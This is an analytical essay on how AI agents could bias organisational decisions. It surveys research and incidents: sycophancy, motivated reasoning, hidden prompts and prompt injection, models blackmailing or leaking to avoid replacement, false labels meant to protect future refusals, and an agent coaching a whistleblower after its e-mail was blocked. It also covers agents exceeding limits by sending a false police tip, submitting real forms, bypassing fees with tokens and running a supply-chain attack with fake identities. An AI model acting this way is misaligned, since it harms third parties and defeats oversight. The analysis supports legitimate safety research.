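Outside paid surveys, persuasive models have trouble getting people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that fifteen minutes of sustained text conversation is hard to reproduce in ordinary life. This obstacle is much smaller at work, where a buyer consults the assistant as part of the job and the committee has to read something before it votes.

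Colleagues argue back, which should weaken a model's influence, but these experiments hardly tested this. Each participant in the studies of politics, donations and funds faced a single persuader, and nobody argued for the other side. The closest evidence is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. If knowledge of pumps works like knowledge of policy, an expert committee would be harder to persuade, but only slightly. It might be much harder to persuade if one member had prepared a case for D, and researchers should test that.

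Studies have only partly tested how real stakes affect persuasion. The donations and fund choices involved real money, and the AI still beat the human persuaders, but the sums were small and no participant had to defend the choice to a manager a year later. The Bayreuth experiment is some evidence that a modest incentive doesn't make people immune to bad advice. It is still unknown whether the prospect of blame would make them immune.

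Repeated contact could work in either direction. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Suppose a monthly conversation adds 10 points, 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, and the effects simply add up. Then the total just after each conversation approaches

10 + 4 + 1.6 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points,

and falls only to about 7 before the next. Fading would matter much less than it does after a single conversation. But people may also get bored or learn the assistant's habits, in which case the later conversations add less. Hackenburg and colleagues list the question among those for future research.

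The evaluations have not tested trust built up over time, which is the kind that matters most at work. Their persuaders were strangers, whereas a hospital's assistant may have produced two hundred sound summaries before the misleading one. OpenAI's old forecast that people become less vigilant as models become more accurate would apply here, as would the finding that people barely notice inaccurate claims even from a stranger. But a long record also gives staff more chances to notice the assistant's errors, and a few embarrassing mistakes could teach them to check. Human advisers benefit from familiarity too, so the AI's persuasive advantage over human strangers may not extend to a colleague whom the committee has trusted for years.

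The assistant also has access to the hospital's files. Tailoring had a small effect in these experiments, 0.4 points, but the researchers gave the models only a participant's opinions and some demographic details, so the result does not show that access to files matters little. With the files, an assistant can cite last year's failure rates, the ward's complaints and the terms of the old contract, and relevant facts moved people most in these experiments. The files can also make the advice better, and a buyer with access to them can check it. These studies did not measure how far an organisation's staff follow a one-sided case that a model has built from the organisation's records.

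## Where a harmful lean could come from

In most of the experiments on deference and persuasion, researchers chose which option the model should favour, either by tossing a coin or by instructing the model. In an ordinary company, a harmful lean would need another cause. It could be a by-product of training, or it could come from an instruction that users don't see, a passage planted in a document the model reads, or an aim of the model's own.

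A lean can do harm even if nobody chose its direction. Suppose that in each of 100 purchases both suppliers are defensible but one is slightly better, and that buyers on their own would pick the better one 70 times. If they follow an assistant whose lean is unrelated to quality, they will pick the better one only about 50 times.

### What a model expects the data to show

Models learn expectations about the world in training, such as that alcohol is more likely than a vaccine to cause cancer. These expectations can affect the many choices an agent makes when it analyses data. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested this by giving four agents the same numbers with different descriptions.

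In the medical task, the agents used 20,000 invented health records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was alcohol use, COVID-19 vaccination or just "X". In the other tasks, they looked for manipulation in an election (in Venezuela, the United States or an unnamed country) and forecast whether an attack would succeed (by Turkey on Cyprus, by China on Taiwan or between unnamed states). Yang had already asked each agent which of these claims it considered more likely, without giving it any data. The main experiment had 1,800 runs across all the variations.

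The models' conclusions mostly followed expectations. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently concluded that the exposure caused cancer when it was described as alcohol, but not when it was described as a vaccine. GLM-5.2 blamed alcohol in every run and the vaccine in 12 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol was much steadier. Its yes-or-no answers stayed largely the same in the medical and military tasks whatever the description, but shifted somewhat in the election task.

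Yang acknowledges that it can be rational to draw different conclusions from the same data, because a surprising claim needs stronger evidence. If an analyst starts out 90 per cent sure that alcohol causes the cancer and 1 per cent sure that the vaccine does, data that are ten times more likely if the exposure is harmful than if it isn't should raise those figures to about 99 and 9 per cent. Sensible expectations about vaccines were also misleading in the main experiment, because Yang had built the data so that the exposure was harmful even when the label said vaccine.

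The agents' choices of method are harder to defend. The correct analysis adjusts for differences between patients before the exposure. A flawed analysis also adjusts for follow-up visits and medication after it, which makes the harm look smaller in these data. Yang then built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same flawed adjustment made it look harmful. An agent that simply thought the adjustment suited vaccines better than alcohol would use it more for vaccines in both datasets. The table shows how often each agent's preferred analysis included the adjustment.

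| Agent | Harmful exposure, called alcohol | Harmful exposure, called vaccine | Harmless exposure, called alcohol | Harmless exposure, called vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM-5.2 used the flawed method more often for whichever label made its result fit their expectations. Claude did so only in the first dataset. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, the selective use of evidence to protect a prior belief. "Suggestive" seems about right, since only two of the four agents showed a full reversal.

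Even a rational prior can mislead an organisation that doesn't know its agent has applied one. Suppose a committee and its agent both start by giving a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, and the data are nine times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Both should end up at 50 per cent. But if the agent reports that the matter is evenly balanced, and the committee takes this as a description of the data alone, the committee will see no reason to move from 10 per cent and will have applied the same scepticism twice. At the hospital group, a little-known supplier with very few recorded failures could lose out to a famous one this way.

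More precise instructions partly helped. When Yang told GLM-5.2 to estimate the total effect of the exposure, the share of runs in which it blamed the vaccine rose from 12 to 28 per cent, and then to 46 per cent when the instructions also made clear which measurements came after the exposure. The share for alcohol stayed at 100 per cent. To write such instructions, the user must already know the right analysis. Removing the suppliers' names before the agent compares failure rates would be easier, although a model might still recognise a well-known pump from its specifications.

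### Agreement with the person asking

People often like to hear that they are right, so training on human judgements can teach a model to agree with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. Cohen and Hage-Youssef measured a similar tendency in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, using a business decision with a range of defensible answers. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to set the launch price of a premium T-shirt, and collected more than 350,000 recommendations. The brief gave a unit cost of $12 and a price range of $40 to $95 for comparable shirts. Without any suggestion, Claude recommended $64 on average and GPT $57.

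Both models changed their prices when the request mentioned somebody else's. When the suggestion was $78, Claude's average price rose by about $5 if it came from an intern and by more than $8 if it came from the consultancy McKinsey. Claude hardly reacted to suggestions of $10 or $1,000, but GPT's price still changed by several dollars. Much of this is reasonable, because a recommendation from McKinsey is some evidence of what the right price is.

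The effect on Claude was far larger once it had given a price. The user asked whether it was sure, then mentioned the other price and its source. After one such message, Claude adopted a moderately higher or lower price in at least 97 per cent of conversations, largely regardless of who had suggested it. It adopted $160, far too much for this kind of shirt, in 13 per cent of conversations after one message and 83 per cent after up to five increasingly assertive ones. It eventually accepted $10, which was below cost, in only 13 per cent. GPT adopted moderately different prices in about 30 per cent of conversations after one message and under 70 per cent after five, and it never accepted $160 or $10.

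Claude also changed its reasons. In one conversation it recommended $48 as a competitive launch price. When it was told that an intern had suggested $160, it replied that the shirt's quality put it in the luxury range and that $160 was the sounder strategy. A manager who saw only the second reply would not know that the number came from an intern.

The two models tested are the small ones in their families, and the only product was a T-shirt. Cohen and Hage-Youssef dropped a third model, Gemini 3 Flash, because its answers were unreliable. It had shown little sensitivity to suggested prices, so leaving it out makes the problem look more widespread than it may be.

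An assistant that agrees with the buyer has little influence on the buyer's choice, because the buyer already favoured that option. The harm comes later, when the committee reads the memo as a second opinion and believes that two advisers favour Supplier B when there is only one.

Models can also go along with requests that aren't defensible. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated a founder who was closing his company, had paid himself $35,000 and wanted the payment removed from the records. In 20 runs for each model, DeepSeek V4 changed or created records that could hide evidence every time, GPT-5.5 did so 13 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. The researchers had refined the scenario against particular models, so this isn't a fair ranking, but the results suggest that training doesn't have to produce an assistant this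 obliging.

### Instructions the user doesn't see

A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives the model a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the model receives with every request and the user normally doesn't see. A developer, a software vendor or an employee with the right access could use this prompt to favour a supplier without asking the model to say anything false. For example, if only supplier B has a broad product range, an instruction to value a broad range would be enough.

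Instructions can also bias advice by accident. Warwick Business School's *Caution* examines a system prompt for Claude, about 22,600 words long, that apparently leaked in May 2025. One rule in the prompt was not to correct a user's terminology, so an analyst who calls a share a "sustainable dividend stock" might never learn that the description is out of date. Another rule, to lead with recent information, could cause Claude to leave long-term commitments out of a summary. The article is commentary and doesn't compare analyses made with and without these rules. It also claims that Claude avoids hedging by default, even though it reports that the prompt instructs Claude to flag uncertain answers.

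In the Greenfields trial, the agents took sides because of instructions the analysts couldn't see, so it is much better evidence that hidden instructions work. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes a test of whether a model could steer people towards bad business decisions. Stronger steering also raised suspicion.

A vendor has good reasons not to try this. Customers would leave if they found out, and a written instruction is easier to prove than a lean that comes from training. But proving it requires access to the prompt, which a hospital that rents its assistant may not have. The hospital could instead swap the suppliers' names on some old bids and see whether the ranking changes. That would expose an instruction to favour B by name, but not one to favour broad product ranges.

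### Text planted in a document

The hospital's assistant receives its instructions and the six bids as text, and it may not distinguish between them. A bidder could include a passage addressed to the assistant in its bid, hoping the assistant will follow it. This is called prompt injection. It needs no cooperation from the hospital or the vendor, and the bidder has an obvious motive.

Some indirect evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a set of simulations published in June 2025. In one, an agent that handled e-mail for a fictional defence contractor received a request for confidential blueprints from a sender who claimed, without proof, to represent a rival company. All 16 models that Anthropic tested sent the documents in at least some runs. Anthropic compares this to people falling for phishing.

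But the message did very little by itself. The agents in those runs also had instructions to promote American interests, which clashed with their company's new direction. In runs without a conflict or a threat to replace the agent, one model leaked once in 100 attempts and the other 15 never did. So a false message can trigger harm when something else already inclines the agent towards it. This is weak evidence about whether a sentence hidden in a bid would work on an agent with no such inclination.

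A planted passage also leaves evidence of cheating in the bidder's own document, and a hospital that found it could exclude the bidder. The risk of exclusion deters cheating only if somebody reads the document, but the buyer uses the assistant to avoid reading six hundred pages.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

The same set of simulations became famous for blackmail. Anthropic gave each model the role of Alex, an agent that read a fictional company's e-mail and could send messages without approval. The e-mails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace Alex with another system and was having an affair. They also implied that colleagues had already tried to change his mind and that nobody above him could be reached in time.

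Anthropic varied whether Alex was instructed to serve American interests, a goal Alex's company was abandoning, and whether Alex faced replacement. It ran each model through each version 100 times, and the table gives the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goal | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaked blueprints: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
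| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. The middle column is the best evidence that a model had aims of its own, because nobody had given Alex a goal and the replacement system had the same priorities. Claude Opus 4 mostly continued to blackmail in that version. GPT-4.1 stopped, so its blackmail in the first column depended on the goal in its instructions.

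The instructions still had a large effect on Claude Opus 4. Across the goals Anthropic tried in the blueprint scenario, the rate of leaking ranged from 2 per cent, when the goal was to put ethical principles first, to 84 per cent, when it was about individual autonomy. In the version with both pressures, telling the model not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the rate of blackmail from 96 to 37 per cent.

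Readers may object that the scenario is contrived, and Anthropic concedes much of this. The researchers deliberately closed off the harmless options and adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also placed the important facts close together, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was to have "results that are visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers.

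Anthropic replies that realism might make the behaviour worse. In 500 further runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was being tested. It blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. But Anthropic admits that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what determined its behaviour. A model continuing the e-mails as a thriller might produce both the threat and the statement that the situation was real.

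The simulations show that such behaviour is possible but give almost no indication of how often it would happen. In June 2025 Anthropic said it knew of no case in real use, but that was before the unauthorised access to real computer systems described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Blackmail is also a poor example of a harmful lean, because Johnson would know that somebody was threatening him, while a hospital given a biased ranking of suppliers would not notice anything wrong.

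### What changed in later models

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical version of that post, attribute the earlier failures mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model was given an e-mail account and placed in a crisis, it fell back on patterns from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI, and continued the prompt as if it were the start of a dramatic story.

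Some of their experiments support this explanation. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. If the explanation is right, the word "aims" may overstate what the model had, but Johnson would still have received the same e-mail.

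The researchers also found that training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations like those in the tests only reduced average misbehaviour across three tests from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. Conversations in which the assistant advised users on the users' own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment.

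The perfect scores therefore don't all mean the same thing. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios like those in the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising an evaluation. That rate is far below Claude Opus 4's 96 per cent, which is no longer a sensible figure to quote about Claude, but the increase is a reason to doubt Sonnet 4.5's original score of zero.

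### A quieter lean

Lynch and colleagues found something closer to a lean when they asked models to label transcripts. In each of 18 transcripts, an AI agent refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, for example by declining to help with mass surveillance. The model only had to state whether the agent had followed the instructions, so the correct label was "non-compliant".

In one version of the prompt, developers would use the non-compliant transcripts to discourage non-compliance in future models. In another, they would use the compliant transcripts to discourage compliance. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74 per cent of the time in the first version and 3 per cent in the second, although the transcripts were identical. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 86 and 17 per cent. Nobody had asked either model to protect future refusals, but some of their reasoning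 gave that as the purpose of the false label.

Other developers' models had much lower rates, 11 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the first version. But the researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, and searched less for subjects that might affect the others. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 7 per cent, mostly because the model then refused to give a label, as an honest objector would.

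This is stronger evidence than the blackmail for the argument about organisations, because the task was routine and the output was a single word that a reviewer would have no reason to question without opening the transcript. But the result depended on a sentence in the prompt that spelled out what would happen to each label. When the researchers left that sentence out, Mythos Preview's error rate was 28 per cent, and they found no mention of consequences in the reasoning they inspected.

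### The agent that helped a whistleblower

The hardest case to judge is another simulation by Lynch and colleagues. They placed Claude Opus 4.5, as Atlas, in a fictional safety team at Anthropic, with access to staff messages and files. Its instructions included doing the right thing even when that was hard. The company was about to announce that a new model could withstand 150 examples of a technique for breaking through its safeguards. Atlas found an older test in which the model had failed at 15 examples.

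Atlas raised this with the head of evaluations, the team leader and finally the chief executive. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) reported that the chief executive was a fictional version of Dario Amodei, who runs the real Anthropic. The fictional Amodei replied that he had reviewed the evidence and would proceed, and Atlas accepted that the decision was his. Then the company released the model, the head of evaluations resigned and the older files disappeared.

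Atlas tried to e-mail outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave Jenny, a junior researcher, a link to the evidence, explained how a person could take the matter outside, and kept her informed as outsiders praised the false result. When she decided to post in a channel shared with other companies, Atlas helped her word the post to look like an ordinary question about methods. Researchers elsewhere then asked Anthropic to repeat the test. The limits on Atlas's tools had worked, but Atlas still affected the outcome by advising Jenny.

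Many people will approve of what Atlas did. The researchers wrote the scenario so that Atlas's concern was legitimate, and the public claim made a model look much safer than it was. Atlas also warned Jenny that she could lose her job and told her that it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career.

But Atlas couldn't rule out an innocent explanation, and the chief executive had told it he was confident in the result. An agent that works around a final decision whenever the evidence looks this bad will sometimes be mistaken, and a real Jenny would then have risked her career for nothing. Aengus Lynch, who led the research, told the Bureau it was unclear who would be accountable, since nobody had instructed the model to leak or to coach anyone. Under Anthropic's published principles for Claude, hiding risks from the public is an illegitimate use of power, but the model should prefer raising concerns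 or declining to continue over drastic action. Atlas could have only refused to do any more work on the release.

Maury Shenk, who runs the AI alignment company Ordinary Wisdom, objected in the Bureau's article that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome, and that Anthropic has an incentive to present language models as very dangerous. The design partly addresses his objection, because the model that played the staff was instructed never to suggest going outside the company, so that step originated with Atlas. However, the scenario made an outside audit team and a shared channel plainly visible.

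Lynch and colleagues present the case as an early warning, not a forecast. They later ran a revised version 20 times with each of 13 models. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company in three runs, six other models did so in one run each, and the remaining six, including Opus 4.5, never did. This total of nine runs out of 260 excludes any in which a model only coached a person to act. The researchers have no reliable automatic way to count those, because each message can look reasonable on its own.

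## Acting through tools without persuading the person in charge

In the whistleblower simulation, Atlas started advising Jenny because the system had blocked its e-mail to the auditors. If the e-mail had gone out, Atlas wouldn't have needed anyone inside the company to agree. An agent with working tools can start another institution's routine by sending whatever normally triggers it, such as a form, an e-mail, a purchase order or a piece of code.

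When the hospital orders tubing, someone at the supplier, or more likely a program, checks that the order came from the hospital's account and that the product code exists, and the warehouse ships the boxes. Nobody there asks who at the hospital chose the tubing, because finding out would cost more than most orders are worth. This works because a well-formed request usually comes from someone entitled to make it. Suppliers can rely on that less once software can produce well-formed requests that nobody decided to make.

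### Permission, capability and standing

| Term | Question | Invented limits for the hospital's ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | What may the agent do? | Reorder tubing, up to £500 an order |
| Capability | What can it do? | Order anything in the catalogue, in any quantity |
| Standing | What will others accept from it? | Any order from the hospital's account, up to a credit limit of £50,000 |

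People often confuse what an agent is able to do with what it is permitted to do. For instance, a manager may say that an agent "can't" place large orders, meaning that its instructions forbid them. If this agent orders pumps for £20,000, it exceeds its permission, but the pumps still arrive, because an act takes effect when the agent is able to do it and the other side accepts it. Permission makes a difference only if the agent follows its instructions or somebody builds the rule into the software. For example, an order form that rejected anything over £500 would limit the agent's capability to what it is permitted to do.

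The hospital can set permission and capability itself. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, was referring to these when he told Fortune (2026) that the task is increasingly to govern what authority an AI has and which actions need approval. The supplier decides the agent's standing but can't see the agent's instructions. Lawyers have a similar concept for human agents, called apparent authority. A contract can bind a firm even though its employee exceeded orders, if the firm's own conduct led the other side to believe the employee had the authority.

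A model can sometimes get access to a system just by holding the right credential. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude reached data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token. An access token is a string of characters that a server accepts as proof that the sender may use it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one of these cases. During a statistics project by an Anthropic researcher, Claude Mythos 5 obtained a token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database "without paying the fee". No official had agreed to waive the fee, and Claude didn't need one to, because the server accepted the token.

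E-mail works in much the same way, since recipients give a message from an employee's account the same weight they would give the employee. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent e-mails without permission, according to Anthropic's risk report.

Other institutions accept messages from anyone. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) covered tests in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes e-mailed the media and law enforcement about its users' wrongdoing when it was given a command line and told to take initiative. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, said this wasn't possible in normal use and required unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. The following year, a smaller model contacted the police without such instructions.

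### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for random web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny, which quotes Anthropic's account at length, the model wrote that it might have information and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description of a suspect. The model asked the police to get in touch, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

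The instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Most people would probably class a false murder tip as destructive, but Claude had to decide what counted. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, since the task called for examples, but the police couldn't have known it. A tip line has to accept tips from almost anyone, because some frightened witnesses would stay silent if they had to identify themselves.

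A spam filter stopped the tip. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the tip never reached the centre where the police vet such information. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, according to press accounts, or 8 October, according to a note in its own report, and published the case on 9 October.

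The police called the delay unacceptable. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that they were unaware of the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and that they then found it in the site's records. So for ten weeks neither the sender nor the police knew about it.

### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic also described a separate test in which the limit on submitting forms was explicit. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. Several times, when the practice version failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form.

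UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* adds that the model was told to fill in forms up to the last step without submitting them, and that in several cases it expected another confirmation page. UA.News attributes these instructions to the model that sent the murder tip, but Anthropic's own wording, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, shows that they belong to the other test. This affects the remedy because a clearer rule might have prevented the tip, while the form-filling model already had a clear rule and misjudged which click would break it.

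Anthropic did not name the agencies. The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, and that nobody processed them. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* attributes the same figure to Anthropic, which would make it more reliable, but attributing it to the anonymous sources is safer. The applications may well have come from the form-filling test. Neither article says when they were submitted, so it is unclear how long they went unnoticed.

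The applications presumably failed because they were incomplete. A check for completeness protects an institution from careless agents much better than from competent ones. An agent that filled in every field with plausible details would have got further, and the officials would have had to read the application to find the problem.

### The maintainer who refused

In the third case, the agent needed approval from someone who was not in charge of it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent, running on Claude Mythos 5, targeted a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

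Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. Once the maintainer does, the change can reach everyone who uses the software, which is why security specialists call this route a supply-chain attack. The agent proceeded as follows:

1. It researched the people who maintained the project.
2. It proposed a change containing malicious code.
3. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change.
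4. When somebody challenged the change in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

The agent could write the code but lacked the standing to get it accepted. A maintainer has a reason to favour a change that several users request, so the agent invented users to request it. This was manipulation as well as tool use. The agent worked alone, unlike the one in the earlier TaskRabbit test, which needed a researcher to click for it.

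The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It contained the incident about an hour later. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July and ran for up to three days.

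AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. That can't be the full explanation, because some agents went outside the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

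Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44. The runs weren't independent, so 9 out of 43 shouldn't be read as a 21 per cent rate. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI and Anthropic then tried to find out why the attack happened. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the task from a point partway through the original transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays. Three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent. The 83 per cent figure applies only to runs that have already reached that point, and a fresh run often would not.

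In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulation at AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the agent's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

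These edits gave the model a fact rather than a prohibition, so they don't show that a plain ban would have failed. But they weaken the most reassuring explanation, that the agent attacked a real maintainer only because it believed he was fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in models from other developers.

### Agents that trade on someone's behalf

The police and the maintainer had never agreed to deal with an agent. In business, people are starting to deliberately give agents a recognised role, and two experiments at Anthropic show what can go wrong even when an agent does only what it is permitted to do.

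In Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, and staff talked it into bad deals. A shop assistant who wants to give a large discount usually has to ask a manager, who hasn't heard the customer's story. When a model both hears the story and sets the price, the customer only has to persuade the model. At the hospital, a sales representative who can't persuade the buyer might have more success with the ordering agent. The small Claude model that gave up its T-shirt prices when a user pushed back would lose money for any organisation that used it to negotiate.

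The second experiment, Project Deal, let agents bargain with each other. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees each got $100 to spend in a one-week market in December 2025. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and their preferred bargaining style. Agents then wrote the listings, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone, and the employees met at the end to hand over the goods. In the run whose deals were honoured, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

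Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Across 161 items that sold in at least two versions, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was $20.05, so each gap was about an eighth of the price. When an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, against $18.63 when Opus was on both sides. One buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

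People with the weaker agent didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had used both models, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time.

This isn't very surprising, because someone who sells a bike for $38 doesn't see that it sold for $65 in another version of the market. The Greenfields analysts couldn't see their agent's effect either, since only a comparison between groups could reveal it. The participants' instructions about negotiating style also made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got more, but only because they opened with higher prices. Better instructions may therefore do little to make up for a weaker model.

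A purchasing department would have some protection that these employees lacked. The hospital knows what it paid for tubing last year and can ask other hospitals what they pay, whereas second-hand goods with a median price of $12 have no obvious market value. Losses would be hardest to spot in one-off purchases and in terms other than price, such as the length of a contract. The participants were also colleagues trading for fun, whereas a supplier whose profits depended on the result would presumably choose its agent more carefully.

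### How much comfort to take from the lack of harm

Few people were harmed in these incidents, nearly all of which were tests. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the intrusions it had disclosed earlier. AISI has found no real-world harm from its own incident. It also stresses that developers don't offer these models to the public in the configurations it used, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Mint reports that in one of the earlier intrusions, an unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was a real organisation.

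All this is a good reason not to treat the incidents as a forecast of what an office assistant will do, but a weaker reason to feel safe, because not every case was a test. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, distinguishes tests from internal use. The researcher with the statistics project was doing ordinary work when the model got around the fee.

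The harm was also small in large part because of who happened to be on the receiving end. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The outcome in Philadelphia depended less on chance, because staff there normally review tips before investigators act on them, and a person would probably have read this one if the filter hadn't caught it. No published account explains why the filter caught it. If the reason was the empty contact fields, the same filter would also catch a tip from a frightened witness who wanted to stay anonymous.

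Vigilance protects less well when attempts are cheap. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each maintainer wrongly accepts one malicious change in 100. A single attempt then fails 99 per cent of the time. If an agent tries 200 projects and the maintainers decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

In practice the decisions wouldn't be independent. With 200 attempts, any of 200 people could raise the alarm, and GitHub can close an account after the first complaint, so the true figure should be lower. How much lower depends on how easily the agent can open another account, which AISI's agent had already considered doing.

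Mint cites an expert who told Reuters he suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. This is only a suspicion, but it is more plausible given that nobody knew about the murder tip for ten weeks. Recipients can't easily discover such incidents themselves, because what reaches them looks like an ordinary request, so they depend on the sender to check its own logs and disclose what it finds. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), White House officials told Axios after Anthropic's disclosures that notifying those affected "is not optional".

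Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works. It has also built tools that blocked all the described cases when it reran them, although that is easier than catching a case nobody has seen before. The hospital can't cut off its agent's internet access, because the agent has to reach suppliers to order tubing. It could instead cap the order form at £500 and ask suppliers to refuse larger orders from the agent's account, which would reduce the agent's capability and standing to what the hospital permits. Neither measure would stop the agent from placing forty £400 orders for tubing that nobody needs.

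## The same model advising many organisations

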